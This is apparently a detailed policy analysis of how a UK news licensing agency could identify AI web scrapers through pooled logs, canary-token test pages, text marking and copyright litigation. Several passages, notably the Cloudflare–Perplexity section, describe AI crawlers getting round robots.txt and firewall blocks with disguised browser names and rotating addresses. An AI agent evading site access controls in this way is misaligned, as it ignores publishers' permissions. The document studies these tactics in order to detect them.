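To add up a visitor's reading across newspapers, an analyst needs an identifier that stays the same on each site. Network addresses are the obvious choice because ordinary server logs already contain them. Cookies don't work because browsers don't show one site's cookies to another. Subscriber accounts could work if the same email address appeared at several publishers, but most casual readers have no account, and a scraper can use a different email address each time.

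An address is useful only for a limited time, because internet providers move addresses between customers. In a 2020 experiment described in *Good Bot, Bad Bot*, Li, Amin Azad and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by grouping each address's requests into sessions that ended after 30 minutes without activity. They set up 100 websites that they never advertised to people, so practically every visitor would be a bot, and collected all the logs on a central server. Over seven months, the sites received 26.4 million requests from 287,017 addresses.

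The experiment gives some support for pooling. Of the bots that tried to guess passwords, 99.6% made fewer than ten attempts on a site before moving to another, so the pooled logs showed far more of their activity than any one site's log. But about 70% of bot addresses were active for less than a day, and 64% belonged to residential networks. The bots in the experiment were mostly looking for security holes, not news articles, and the data is now six years old. Even so, totaling each address's traffic over a month would be a poor way to find bots that change address every day.

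Browser names are also unreliable for linking visits. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) matched AI chatbots to the bots that supplied their content. It found that Solar's scrapers used only ordinary browser names, while Kimi's appeared to rotate through a long list of names, possibly to avoid detection. Counting each name as a new visitor would make one busy scraper look like many light readers, but ignoring names would combine a family's phones and laptops into one visitor.

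Connection fingerprints are harder to change. Li and colleagues checked 30,233 visitors that claimed to be Chrome or Firefox and found that 86.2% had the fingerprints of something else, usually a simple programming tool. But a fingerprint identifies the software, not who is running it. Two unrelated scrapers built with the same tool can have identical fingerprints, as can two readers using the same version of Chrome.

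These clues work better together. If the same address visits three newspapers within the same hour, with the same unusual fingerprint and at the same steady pace, the visitor is very likely one program. To make that comparison, NLA would need accurate times and fingerprints from every publisher, not just monthly totals of articles read.

An analyst can also look for links between addresses. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes a tool that groups addresses by network block, a range of neighbouring addresses, because per-address request limits no longer hold crawlers back. Grouping works well against a scraper that rents servers with neighbouring addresses from one hosting company, but less well if the block belongs to a mobile network, where it would mix the scraper's requests with those of even more users.

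### Scrapers that use household connections

A scraper can avoid this kind of link by going through other people's home or mobile connections, known as residential proxies. Suppose it fetches the 900 articles in Jones's example through 900 different homes. The three newspapers would record hundreds of visitors who read one article each, and no address would appear at more than one newspaper, so pooling the addresses would not help detect the scraper.

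*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) describes these proxies as larger and more widely spread than older kinds. Its researchers joined three services through which people share their internet connections, PacketStream, IPRoyal and Honeygain, and confirmed that the services used the bandwidth solely to relay proxy traffic. The researchers then trained software that recognised the traffic early and with high precision. However, they were working from the household's end, where they could see both the connection to the proxy service and the request to the website, whereas a newspaper receives only the request.

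The household may also contain real readers. Somebody might read the Guardian while a scraper uses the same connection to fetch the Telegraph's archive. If an analyst counted the address as one visitor, the household would appear to be doing the scraping.

Pooled logs might still reveal the scraper through the articles it collects. Human readers concentrate on popular stories and rarely open many of the others, but a scraper copying a whole site has no need to fetch any story twice. If several hundred one-page visitors together opened every article exactly once, including little-read planning notices, they would look suspicious as a group. The evidence would be stronger if a similar group did the same at two other newspapers on the same night. This method would require a record of which articles each visitor opened, and it would work best against complete copying. A scraper that took only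 the most popular stories would be much harder to distinguish from human readers.

Li and colleagues connected addresses more directly, by putting a code in the links on each page of their sites that recorded which address had received the page. Of the 1.25 million requests with a valid code, 43% came from a different address than the one in the code, because some bots used one group of addresses to find pages and another to fetch them. Many of these requests came from crawlers that identify themselves, such as Googlebot, and none came from the malicious bots in the experiment. A shared code therefore shows that two addresses are connected, but not that the bot using them is malicious.

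Even a successful link does not identify the company behind the requests. Digiday quotes Frederick, who once used this kind of disguise and now helps publishers defend against it, as saying it is nearly impossible to tie particular crawls to particular AI companies with certainty when the requests go through shared proxies. Identifying who eventually uses the articles requires other evidence.

### The pilot with Newsquest and three national titles

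Brooker reports that NLA tried the approach in a pilot with Newsquest and three national titles. It identified companies in Eastern Europe and the Asia-Pacific region that were scraping the publishers' sites, and some of the companies asked for licence terms.

The requests for licence terms are the best public evidence that the service can produce useful leads. A company that had never accessed the articles would have little reason to ask what a licence costs, so the requests support at least some of the identifications. They also suggest that some of these companies were willing to pay, or at least to find out the price, after being identified.

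But NLA has given no counts. Its description would fit whether two of three companies asked for terms or two of 60. It also hasn't given an error rate, the share of flagged visitors that were actually readers or permitted bots. This rate can't be worked out from the companies that asked for terms, because the mistakes are mostly among those that denied scraping, didn't reply or never received a letter.

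The pilot also had no comparison group. NLA could have measured what pooling added by searching each publisher's logs separately, then searching the combined logs with the same effort and comparing the companies it found. Without that comparison, NLA can't rule out that Newsquest would have found the same companies alone if it had hired a good analyst. The pilot probably also found the easier cases. NLA could name the companies, which suggests that they left a traceable address or some other clue. A scraper that spread its requests across thousands of home internet connections would be much harder to name.

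A proper test would need visitors whose identity is already known. Li and colleagues point out that researchers need accurately labelled bots and people to build a good detector, but need a good detector to label them. Their empty websites received visits from bots but not from readers. For *FP-Inconsistent*, researchers bought visits from bot services and gave each service its own web address, so they knew which requests it had sent.

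In *BOTracle*, Kadel, See and colleagues (2024) used real traffic from an online business with 40 million page visits a month, with known account holders as their human group. NLA could similarly use long-standing subscribers, but it would have to choose them carefully because Le Monde has found scrapers with subscriptions. For its known bots, NLA could use those run by the monitoring firms it already licenses, though these firms have less reason to hide their bots than unlicensed scrapers do.

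The human group would also have to be large. If the test flagged none of 300,000 known readers, NLA could be 95% confident that the true false positive rate was below 1 in 100,000. A trial with a few hundred volunteers could show that the system doesn't fail badly, but it would be far too small to confirm the 99.98% in the illustration.

### Readers' data

Pooling affects readers' privacy because NLA can't compare scrapers' traffic without also comparing readers' traffic. UK data protection law covers information about any living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, including through online identifiers. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing network address can be personal data in a website operator's hands if the operator has legal means of identifying the subscriber through the internet provider. The decision predates Brexit and remains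 part of UK case law. An address that a company uses only for its servers usually reveals nothing about a person, but a publisher often can't tell which addresses those are until after the analysis. The safest course is to treat all addresses as personal data.

Kang and colleagues had their volunteers use a researcher's laptop to avoid recording the volunteers' own addresses. A newspaper can't do that with its readers, so the newspaper and NLA both need a lawful basis for using the data. Consent would work badly because any scraper could refuse it. The most likely basis is legitimate interests, which depends on whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the processing is necessary to achieve it, and whether the reader's interests outweigh it.

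Protecting articles from unlicensed copying is a purpose that is easy to defend. *How to prevent data extraction bots from collecting publicly available data*, guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), recommends combining instructions to bots with blocking measures. The guidance isn't binding in the UK, and it concerns sites protecting themselves, not rivals pooling their records.

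Necessity is harder to show, because a publisher would need some reason to think that its own logs weren't enough. The comparison missing from the pilot would help here too. Most readers probably expect a newspaper to look out for bots, but fewer would expect NLA to work out that the same person reads the Telegraph, the Guardian and a local paper. The articles a person reads may also suggest their politics, religion or illness, and data protection law gives such information extra protection.

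The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of recognised interests, including the detection of crime, for which an organisation doesn't have to weigh its purpose against the individual's interests. NLA would be unwise to rely on crime detection for the whole service, because copyright infringement can be a crime but a dispute over an unpaid licence is normally a civil matter.

The most useful safeguard would be to send NLA less data. To apply Jones's test, NLA needs a code for each visitor and the number of articles that visitor read, but not the articles' titles. If a group of visitors later looked suspicious, publishers could supply the titles for that group alone. Under this arrangement, NLA could not search everybody's records for scrapers that divide up a newspaper's output, so publishers would have to decide whether finding those scrapers was worth the extra intrusion of sharing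 every visitor's titles.

Publishers could also scramble the network addresses before sending them. A simple scrambling formula is weak protection, because the older and still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can scramble them all in minutes and look up the matches. If the publishers shared a secret key that NLA didn't have, the same address would still produce the same code at every newspaper, but NLA couldn't reverse it. NLA could then ask a publisher to reveal only the addresses that failed the test.

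If publishers scrambled the addresses, NLA could no longer tell whether a code came from a mobile network or a hosting company. Publishers would have to attach that information before scrambling, or shared addresses would bring the probability back down to 4%. The codes would still be personal data for anyone who could reverse them, so scrambling would reduce the publishers' legal duties but not remove them.

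Those duties include telling readers about the sharing, deleting the records when they are no longer useful, and agreeing in writing who is responsible for what. The UK regulator lists matching personal data from several sources among the activities that call for a formal risk assessment beforehand. If a publisher also used scripts to read details from visitors' devices, the separate rules on cookies and similar technology would apply. NLA has not said which safeguards it uses.

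### What rival publishers can share

The participating publishers also compete with one another. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and these can include exchanges of information that help rivals predict each other's plans. An exchange can still break the law if the information passes through an intermediary such as NLA.

Sharing a suspected bot's address, fingerprint and visit times is unlikely to cause trouble, because these details reveal little about how a newspaper runs its business. A recent count of subscribers by article is more sensitive, since it would show a rival which stories sell subscriptions. Future subscription prices should not be in the pool at all. Publishers already release some readership data, including through NLA's Newsworthy service, but the raw logs contain much more detail.

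NLA can reduce the risk by keeping the logs to itself and giving each publisher only its own results and the general trends that Jones has promised. In a small group, though, even a total can reveal one publisher's figures. If three publishers contributed to a total, two of them could combine their figures and subtract them to find the third's. A larger pool makes this harder, so having many small publishers is an advantage here.

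Each publisher should also decide for itself what to do about a suspected scraper. An agreement among competing newspapers to block a particular company would raise a different and more serious competition question than sharing evidence about a bot, and joint licensing needs its own rules.

### Blocking a visitor and writing to a company

The technology writer Molly White, quoted in *Fighting bots is fighting humans* (Willison, 2024), argues that any limit a site sets will admit some bots and shut out some people. She fears that media companies will go too far in trying to keep AI scrapers away.

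Cloudflare's data suggests that she is right to worry. Giotsas and Fayed found that websites limited requests from addresses that internet providers share among customers three times as often as requests from other addresses. Yet the typical proportion of requests that came from bots was almost the same, at 4.8% for the shared addresses and 4.7% for the others, and on average the shared addresses had fewer bots. Their users were apparently limited more often because so many people used each address.

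NLA can fairly reply that it is looking for companies to write to, and that identifying a visitor doesn't automatically block it. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites earlier research which found that many sites check for signs of automated browsing without necessarily acting on the result. Sending a letter also leaves time to correct a mistake, because NLA first has to find out who controls the address. If it is a mobile network or a large office, NLA has a good reason to stop. That check would remove many of the 3,000 shared addresses in the illustration before anyone received an accusation.

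The reply is weaker if publishers put a list of suspicious addresses straight into their blocking software, as many would be tempted to do. Frederick recommends that publishers use the toughest defences they can, including checking that a visitor is human on the first page load. Following this advice would make scraping a newspaper more expensive, but it would also annoy some readers, and those on shared addresses would probably have the most trouble. NLA could limit the damage by telling publishers how confident it is in each identification and marking addresses that several people may share. It could also let a flag expire after a day or so, since the address may belong to somebody else by then.

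## Test pages and copies found elsewhere

Traffic records seldom show who uses scraped articles, so a publisher has to look for the articles in AI products and on other websites.

### Test pages

A publisher can post a page whose contents appear nowhere else and see which AI systems learn them. Suppose a newspaper posts a page about an invented village show in which a pumpkin called Brigadier Plum won first prize. If a chatbot can later name the pumpkin, its operator must have obtained the page. Whoever fetched it should appear in the newspaper's server log.

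HUMAN Security set up test sites of this kind in 2025 and tried to get AI systems to scrape them. In *Third-party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies* (Waugh, 2025), the firm's Bryan Becker says of the systems that "they actually never came, but then they still got the data". The systems' answers indicated that they had the content, and the logs contained the technical signatures of popular scraping services. Becker concluded that AI companies "most likely outsource" the collection.

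He also called the results preliminary and did not say how many sites, AI systems or questions were involved. If a search engine had indexed the test sites, an AI system could instead have taken the text from its search results, and the scraping services might have visited the sites for another customer.

A publisher can tell these explanations apart by giving every visitor a different version of the page and recording who received which. One version might name Brigadier Plum and another Captain Damson. If a chatbot then mentions Captain Damson, the publisher can look up the visit that supplied the name, even if the visitor was identified as Chrome and used a home internet connection. Security researchers call such markers canary tokens, and the 2026 experiment that matched Kimi and Solar to their scrapers used them.

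The match still doesn't show who ran the scraper, and a failed test proves little. The chatbot's data may include the page even if its answers don't mention it, or the scraper may skip a new site that nobody reads.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Cloudflare published a better-documented test in August 2025, after some of its customers complained that Perplexity, an AI search engine, could still read their sites even though they had blocked both of its declared bots. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues report that they bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in robots.txt, and set the firewall to block Perplexity's declared bots. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it described the contents in detail.

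When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared bot, another visitor arrived, identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac and using changing addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. The team ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose bot read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when robots.txt allowed it but the server returned a block page. No disguised visitor followed in either case, which suggests that blocking a declared bot doesn't by itself attract unrelated visitors and makes the Perplexity result more convincing. The robots.txt finding is out of date, though, since Chen and colleagues saw no request for the file from ChatGPT-User in autumn 2026.

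Cloudflare then fingerprinted the disguised visitor and attributed 3 million to 6 million requests a day to it, across tens of thousands of domains. Perplexity's declared bot made another 20 million to 25 million requests a day.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) rejected the attribution, saying that the 3 million to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers, and that Perplexity used it for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, Perplexity made at most 1.5% of the requests that Cloudflare blamed on it. Perplexity also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling, so the usual rules for crawlers shouldn't apply.

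The two accounts conflict less than either company suggested. BrowserBase's customers presumably share a fingerprint, so Cloudflare's total could be far too high. But Perplexity admitted using BrowserBase, and it didn't explain its detailed answers about sites that had blocked its declared bots. The test is therefore good evidence that Perplexity got round the block on those sites, but it is little help in estimating how often Perplexity did so elsewhere. Outsiders can't check the total because Cloudflare didn't publish the fingerprint.

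NLA could make the same mistake if it correctly identified one company's bot and then blamed that company for every visitor with a similar fingerprint.

### What is known about third-party scrapers

In *Publishers versus bots*, Ponsford (2026) quotes Chris Dicker, head of the company that owns Trusted Reviews, as saying that Oxylabs, Exa, Bright Data and many other scrapers are taking the site's content. Ponsford writes only that they "appear" to sell it on to AI companies. Waugh found a scraping company that advertised that "leading AI-powered companies" used it. Press Gazette opened paywalled sites, including the Financial Times, with third-party crawling software.

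Scrapers visit publishers' sites, some can get past paywalls, and at least one claims to have AI companies as customers. It is much harder to find evidence that a particular AI company bought a particular newspaper's articles.

Emmons (2025) reports in *AI Pulse* that evasive scrapers generated nearly three times as much traffic on Akamai's network as AI bots did. He argues that when sites block AI bots, the demand moves to scrapers. Another Akamai document is more cautious, saying that AI companies that can't get a licence "may" outsource the scraping.

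The example Emmons gives doesn't show this happening. In July 2025, a media business began using a tarpit, which slows bots down instead of turning them away. Visits from AI training crawlers dropped sharply, and the crawlers didn't switch to evasive techniques. If his argument is right, scraper traffic to the site should have risen afterwards, but he gives no figures for it.

In a two-week study of traffic associated with 16 well-known AI crawlers and scrapers, HUMAN Security found that unauthorised scrapers regularly used the crawlers' names. A publisher that billed an AI company for every visit under its bot's name could therefore be charging the company for someone else's scraping.

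### Marking real articles

A newspaper could trace copies of its articles by varying harmless wording, since it can't plant invented facts in its news. If an article has 20 places where either of two words would do, such as "began" and "started", the server can produce 2²⁰ versions, or just over a million, and send a different one on each visit. The newspaper could then match a complete copy to the visit it came from.

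A chatbot is more likely to quote a passage than a whole article. If the passage contained 10 of the 20 choices, there would be only 1,024 possible patterns, so about 49 of 50,000 visitors would have received the same one. Passages from other articles would narrow the search further if the same visitor had taken them all. Paraphrasing would destroy the pattern. A careful scraper could also fetch the article twice and change the words that differed.

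Newspapers may still dislike sending visitors different versions of an article. Busy sites usually store one copy of a page and send it to everybody, which is fast and uses little computing power. An editor who receives a legal complaint also needs to know exactly what the article said. Marking only the copies sent to visitors that already look suspicious would avoid most of these problems. With 200 suspects instead of 50,000 visitors, a passage with ten choices would usually be enough to identify one of them.

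### Copies that Text Tracker finds

Brooker says the new service builds on Text Tracker, a tool that scans the web for copies of publishers' content. In *Bottom-line losses*, Aspinall, NLA's head of commercial services, says NLA verifies the infringements and then gets the articles or entire websites taken down. Many of the sites make their money from advertising, and some are clones of a publisher's whole site.

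Aspinall doesn't explain how the software recognises a copy. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a tool that takes a link, title or snippet of text and looks for it through search engines, the plagiarism checker Copyscape and GDELT, a news database. It then ranks the results by similarity. Researchers used it to find websites that regularly reprinted stories from RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

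A simple way to measure how similar two pages are is to count the five-word sequences they share. A 600-word article contains 596 such sequences. If another page has 550 of them, the two texts almost certainly have a common source, but that source may not be the newspaper. Local papers often print agency stories and press releases nearly word for word, so articles in two papers can match closely without either paper having copied the other.

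The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the News Media Association's *Theft Of Journalism Online More Than Doubled In UK In 2021*, the 2023 figure from Aspinall, and the latest from Brooker's report on the launch.

| Year | Removed through Text Tracker | Where the copies were |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 20,000 articles | more than 700 sources |
| 2021 | more than 50,000 articles | 1,000 sites |
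| 2023 | almost 750,000 articles | not stated |
| 2026, to late October | over 150,000 items | not stated |

The apparent surge and steep fall in copying come from counts of what NLA removed, which depend on how hard it looked and on whose behalf. NLA relaunched Text Tracker with a new system in 2020. After the 2021 count, the service covered almost 40 news brands, and NLA was in talks with publishers in four other countries. Haymarket Media, a magazine publisher, more than tripled the number of its titles on the service within a year. Takedown counts for books also depend on effort. TorrentFreak's *Link-Busters Sent a Billion DMCA Takedown Requests to Google Search* attributes Link-Busters' billion reports to a surge in publishers' efforts to have pirated copies removed.

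A few large clones could also account for most of a year's total. In a 2023 headline, Press Gazette reported 700,000 removals in six months. If those were the first six months of the year, only about 50,000 removals came in the second half. Copying is unlikely to have fallen by more than 90% over the summer, so NLA probably shut down some very large sites in the spring.

The totals leave out any copies that NLA failed to find or remove, as well as copies that AI companies hold privately, which a search of the public web can't reach. Waugh cites a report that AI bots get round paywalls by reading the same stories on scraper sites, other publishers' sites and internet archives, so removing a pirate copy may close one of those routes.

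### Wrongful takedown requests

Lumen, a project that collects and studies requests to remove online material, found many wrongful copyright requests, often aimed at local news pages. The Berkman Klein Center's *More Local News Caught in Flood of Unrelated Copyright Takedown Requests* quotes Lumen's view that the pattern pointed to an automated system working "without regard for any possible collateral damage". The finding doesn't concern NLA, but NLA could mistake a syndication partner's licensed copy or an agency story for piracy, and the newspaper accused might be one that NLA represents.

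The only safeguard Aspinall describes is that NLA verifies infringements before it acts, and he doesn't say whether a person does this. Spending one minute on each of the 750,000 articles removed in 2023 would take 12,500 hours, or about seven people working full time for a year, so NLA probably checks whole sites or samples. Either method is good enough for a clone of an entire newspaper, but not for a blog that mixes copied articles with fair quotation.

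Columbia Journalism Review reports that a person may review automated notices when the site is more likely to be using the material legitimately. NLA would benefit from adopting the same rule and keeping a current list of each publisher's licensed partners. Publishers may not catch the mistakes themselves, since at least one has handed the whole job to Text Tracker, according to a case study from the magazine trade body PPA.

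### Asking a chatbot about an article

A publisher can also ask a chatbot about an article and compare its answer with the original. Matching facts prove little, because a fact such as a by-election result could have come from anywhere. But if the chatbot reproduces 300 consecutive words, the system almost certainly had a copy. The model may have memorised the text in training, or the system may have retrieved it a moment earlier for grounding. If the product lets users turn off web search, asking again without it will help show which.

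Many answers fall between these extremes, using different wording but repeating the same unusual details. The publisher should ask about details deep in the article, because headlines and opening lines also appear in search results and on social media. Corral and colleagues noticed that when they blocked the disguised visitor, Perplexity relied on other sources and its answers became less specific. A publisher could use this effect by blocking all suspected bots from half of a set of new articles and comparing the answers about each half.

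A chatbot given a headline and an opening paragraph can also guess a plausible continuation, including stock phrases. To measure how well it guesses, the publisher could give it the opening of an unpublished article and compare its continuation with the real text.

Even an exact match doesn't prove that the AI company scraped the publisher's site. The text could have come by several other routes:

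- The company may have a licence. Le Monde has deals with three major AI companies, according to Tobin, so a chatbot that quotes Le Monde may simply be using what its operator paid for.
- Another site may carry the article with permission, as syndication partners and sister newspapers do.
- An archive may hold it. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) describes an attempt by 20 publishers to keep their content out of Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that AI companies use for training. The Guardian and the Financial Times are among those ending the Internet Archive's access, according to *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling*. Neither measure recalls copies that somebody has already downloaded.
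- A search engine that the publisher allows in may have passed the text on from its index.

An AI company that got the text by one of these routes didn't scrape the site, but it may still have needed permission to use the text. A publisher can rule out most of these routes by choosing articles that it never syndicated or licensed and that it kept out of archives and search engines. Few real articles meet all those conditions, which is why test pages are useful.

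The publisher should keep the exact questions, the full answers, the date, the product's settings and any links cited. It should repeat each question, because chatbots' answers vary, and keep the failures as well as the successes. Close matches for 400 of 500 articles would suggest systematic copying, whereas a match for one could easily have come from a reader's blog.

Sookman (2025) reports that in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* a New York judge allowed copyright claims over AI-generated answers to proceed. The judge found the claims arguable but did not decide whether the answers proved them.

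### From a scraper to an AI product

Reddit, the American discussion site, has tried to follow its content from scraper to AI product. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three companies it accuses of scraping: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the three took its posts from Google's search results instead of from Reddit, so the relevant traffic records were Google's.

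According to figures Reddit obtained from Google under a subpoena, SerpApi made about 1.84 billion automated visits to results pages containing Reddit material in the first 13 days of July 2025, Oxylabs made 781 million and AWMProxy made 482 million. A newspaper's own log seldom contains both company names and volumes. To link a scraper to an AI company, Reddit pointed to SerpApi's website, which listed Perplexity as a customer.

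Reddit then created a test post that, it says, only Google's search engine could crawl. Within hours, Perplexity's answers included the post's contents. Reddit argues that this could have happened only if Perplexity or one of the other defendants had scraped Google's results. That is probably right, but someone who knew the post's address might also have been able to read it through one of Google's own testing tools. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a consultant used one of these tools in 2024 to see what Reddit was sending to Google's crawler.

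The evidence is weakest in connecting the scrapers to the test post. Google's totals show heavy scraping, and the customer list suggests that Perplexity bought something from SerpApi, but neither shows that SerpApi delivered this post. Reddit itself alleges only that Perplexity worked with "one or more" of the three scrapers. Perplexity's lawyers attacked this weakness. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that they mocked the "remarkable" number of steps in the chain and argued that merely buying scraped data doesn't make a company liable.

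SerpApi also denies the substance of the claims. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court largely refused to dismiss the claims about getting round technical barriers, although Rijo notes that three other counts against SerpApi are no longer in the case. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't settle who fetched the post.

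Reddit could fill this gap in its evidence with one entry from Google's log. The entry would have to show that someone using an IP address SerpApi controlled ran a search that returned the test post, after the post went up and before Perplexity repeated it. SerpApi's records might then show which customer ordered the search.

A newspaper that a scraper visits directly is better placed because it controls the log. Suppose it gives each visitor to a test page a different code, and a chatbot repeats the code that the server sent out at 02:14. That is very strong evidence connecting the visit to the AI product. The scraper's identity is now the least certain part, since the 02:14 request may have come through a household connection in Leeds, and the newspaper might need a court order to find out more. But NLA could write to the chatbot's operator without knowing who the scraper was. The operator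 has the page and is much better placed than the newspaper to find out who supplied it.

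## What the evidence must prove in a UK court

If a company that NLA identifies as a scraper refuses to buy a licence, the publishers would have to persuade a court that it had infringed their rights, most likely their copyright. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies across the UK, though Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts. A large case would probably go to the High Court in London.

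The claimants would have to prove that they had the right to sue over the articles, that the defendant copied all or a substantial part of them, and that it did so in the UK. A defendant that relied on an exception would have to prove that the exception applied. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. In the earlier illustration with overlapping readers, a flagged visitor had a 93% chance of being a scraper, which is well above that standard. But the claimants would still have to show that the company they were suing was responsible for the visit.

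Server logs are admissible because the Civil Evidence Act 1995 lets courts accept business records. Someone at the newspaper would have to explain how the log was made and confirm that nobody had altered it. If the case relied on pooled traffic data, the defendant's expert would want to examine NLA's method and error rate. Publishers would also need to keep the original log entries for any suspected scraper, because a code is poor evidence if nobody can trace it to a request.

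### Who can sue

Under the 1988 Act, the copyright owner or an exclusive licensee can sue. A newspaper normally owns the copyright in what its staff write. Freelances keep their copyright unless they sign it away, and news agencies normally keep theirs. A log showing that a bot took 5,000 pages from the Telegraph therefore doesn't prove that the Telegraph can sue over 5,000 articles. A claim built around staff-written stories would be simpler.

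Selling licences for an article doesn't in itself entitle NLA to sue over it. NLA could sue if the publisher transferred the copyright to it or made it the exclusive licensee. The Act also lets some non-exclusive licensees sue, but only if the owner has agreed to this in writing and the infringement is directly connected to something the licensee did under its licence. That connection would be hard to show against a scraper that never dealt with NLA.

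NLA avoided the problem in its case against Meltwater by suing alongside six newspaper publishers, including those of the Guardian and the Telegraph. It could do the same against an AI company, though a court would want to know which publishers were claiming and for which articles.

### What NLA won and lost against Meltwater

Meltwater's software scanned newspaper websites and indexed every word. Clients chose search terms, and Meltwater emailed them links to matching articles, each with the headline, opening words and a short extract around the search term. NLA's licence limited these pieces of text to 256 characters, not counting spaces.

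Meltwater had agreed to take a licence, so the trial in November 2010 was about its clients, represented by the Public Relations Consultants Association. The two sides' lawyers had run six searches, including "BP" and "Olympics", and each side had picked ten results to show the judge.

Mrs Justice Proudman held that some headlines were literary works in their own right and that many of the extracts were a substantial part of an article. She relied on *Infopaq*, a Danish case in which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2009 that even 11 consecutive words could be enough if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Appeal agreed with her in *The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited v Meltwater Holding BV* (2011). It also rejected the argument that a licence for Meltwater should cover its clients, because the clients' computers made further copies. But it softened her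 ruling, holding that "most if not all" of the association's members needed a licence, because a few reports might contain nothing protected.

The association then appealed on the narrower question of whether clients needed a licence just to read a report on Meltwater's website. It accepted that they needed one for reports sent by email, because an emailed copy stays on the computer until somebody deletes it.

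In *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited* (2013), the UK Supreme Court thought that reading a web page did not infringe copyright just because a computer has to copy the page to display it. Reading a pirated book has never infringed copyright, and Lord Sumption saw no reason to treat a web page differently. NLA's barrister argued that the copies weren't temporary, since a user could switch off the computer and leave them in its memory. Lord Sumption replied that on this argument the copyright exception for temporary copies would never cover browsing, and that millions of ordinary people could infringe copyright by coming across a page.

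The judges asked the EU's Court of Justice to confirm their view because it affected internet users across Europe. The court did so in June 2014, ruling that the copies on a user's screen and in the browser's cache may be "made without the authorisation of the copyright holders" (reproduced in SCL's *CJEU Judgment*, 2014).

NLA lost on browsing, but it kept the parts of the earlier rulings that matter most against scrapers. Short extracts can infringe, and clients still need a licence to download or print. The UK Supreme Court also said its decision didn't affect Meltwater's own need for a licence to put articles on its website or make lasting copies. However, Meltwater and the association successfully challenged the licensing scheme in the Copyright Tribunal, according to *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd*, a page by 11 South Square, the barristers'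 chambers that represented NLA's opponents.

An AI company could not easily use the browsing decision to defend an archive of a million articles. But NLA can't cite *Meltwater* as a case where a court found a scraper liable, because the claim against Meltwater itself never went to trial.

### Proving that the company copied enough

A scraper that saves a complete article has copied the whole work, so the court need not decide whether it took a substantial part. The server log shows that the article was sent to a particular address, and a court would readily infer that a computer received it, but the log doesn't show whether that computer kept it. A chatbot answer that matches a test page or a marked article is better evidence of storage, because the chatbot could hardly repeat a code a week later if nobody had stored it.

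Chatbot answers are harder to judge because copyright protects the way a journalist has written a story, not the facts in it. An answer that repeats the headline and first paragraph probably copies protected material, but one that gives a by-election result in new words probably doesn't. Paraphrases are the difficult cases, and publishers would do better to leave most of them out of their evidence.

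Publishers may not have to argue about every article. The Court of Appeal was willing to rule on Meltwater's business as a whole because some of the extracts were bound to be a substantial part of the originals. NLA could use a sample of articles to ask for a similar declaration, which is a formal ruling on who needs a licence. It would need fuller records to claim damages, because those depend on how much the scraper took.

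It would also have to base its claim on the right copyright. In 2001 NLA lost a House of Lords case against Marks & Spencer, which had circulated press cuttings to its staff. NLA had relied on the separate copyright in a newspaper's layout, and the judges held that the layout of one article was not a substantial part of the layout of the whole paper.

A publisher might add a claim for database right, which protects investment in collecting, checking and presenting material. It covers repeatedly and systematically taking small amounts as well as copying a whole collection. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that money spent creating the material doesn't count, and a newspaper spends most of its money creating articles.

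### Where the copying took place

The 1988 Act covers only acts in the UK. If a newspaper's server in London sends an article to a scraper's computer in Virginia, the lasting copy is in Virginia. Routing the request through a home in Leeds might not change that, because any copy there would probably last only while the data passed through. An ordinary server log is therefore weak evidence of a UK infringement, even if every IP address in it is British. The companies identified in NLA's pilot were in Eastern Europe and Asia-Pacific, so this problem may be common.

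In the UK's best-known AI copyright case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the use of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* records that by the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Getty therefore dropped its training claim, the main part of its case, and its database claim fell with it. It also dropped its claim over the images that Stable Diffusion produced, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

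Getty was left with a claim for secondary infringement. A person can commit this by importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad counts if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 the judge held that software could be an "article", but that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's pictures.

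Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. The appeal, which covers only secondary infringement, went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge had required the court order to record that Getty withdrew its main copyright claim and that the court never decided it. The court therefore did not rule that training on other people's work is lawful in the UK.

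The reasoning could even help a newspaper against a third-party scraper. A file of 100,000 scraped articles contains the articles, though a trained model may not, so a British company that bought the file from a scraper abroad might be importing infringing copies. The newspaper would have to show that the buyer knew or had reason to believe the copies were infringing. A clear letter from NLA would make it hard for the buyer to claim ignorance about anything it did afterwards.

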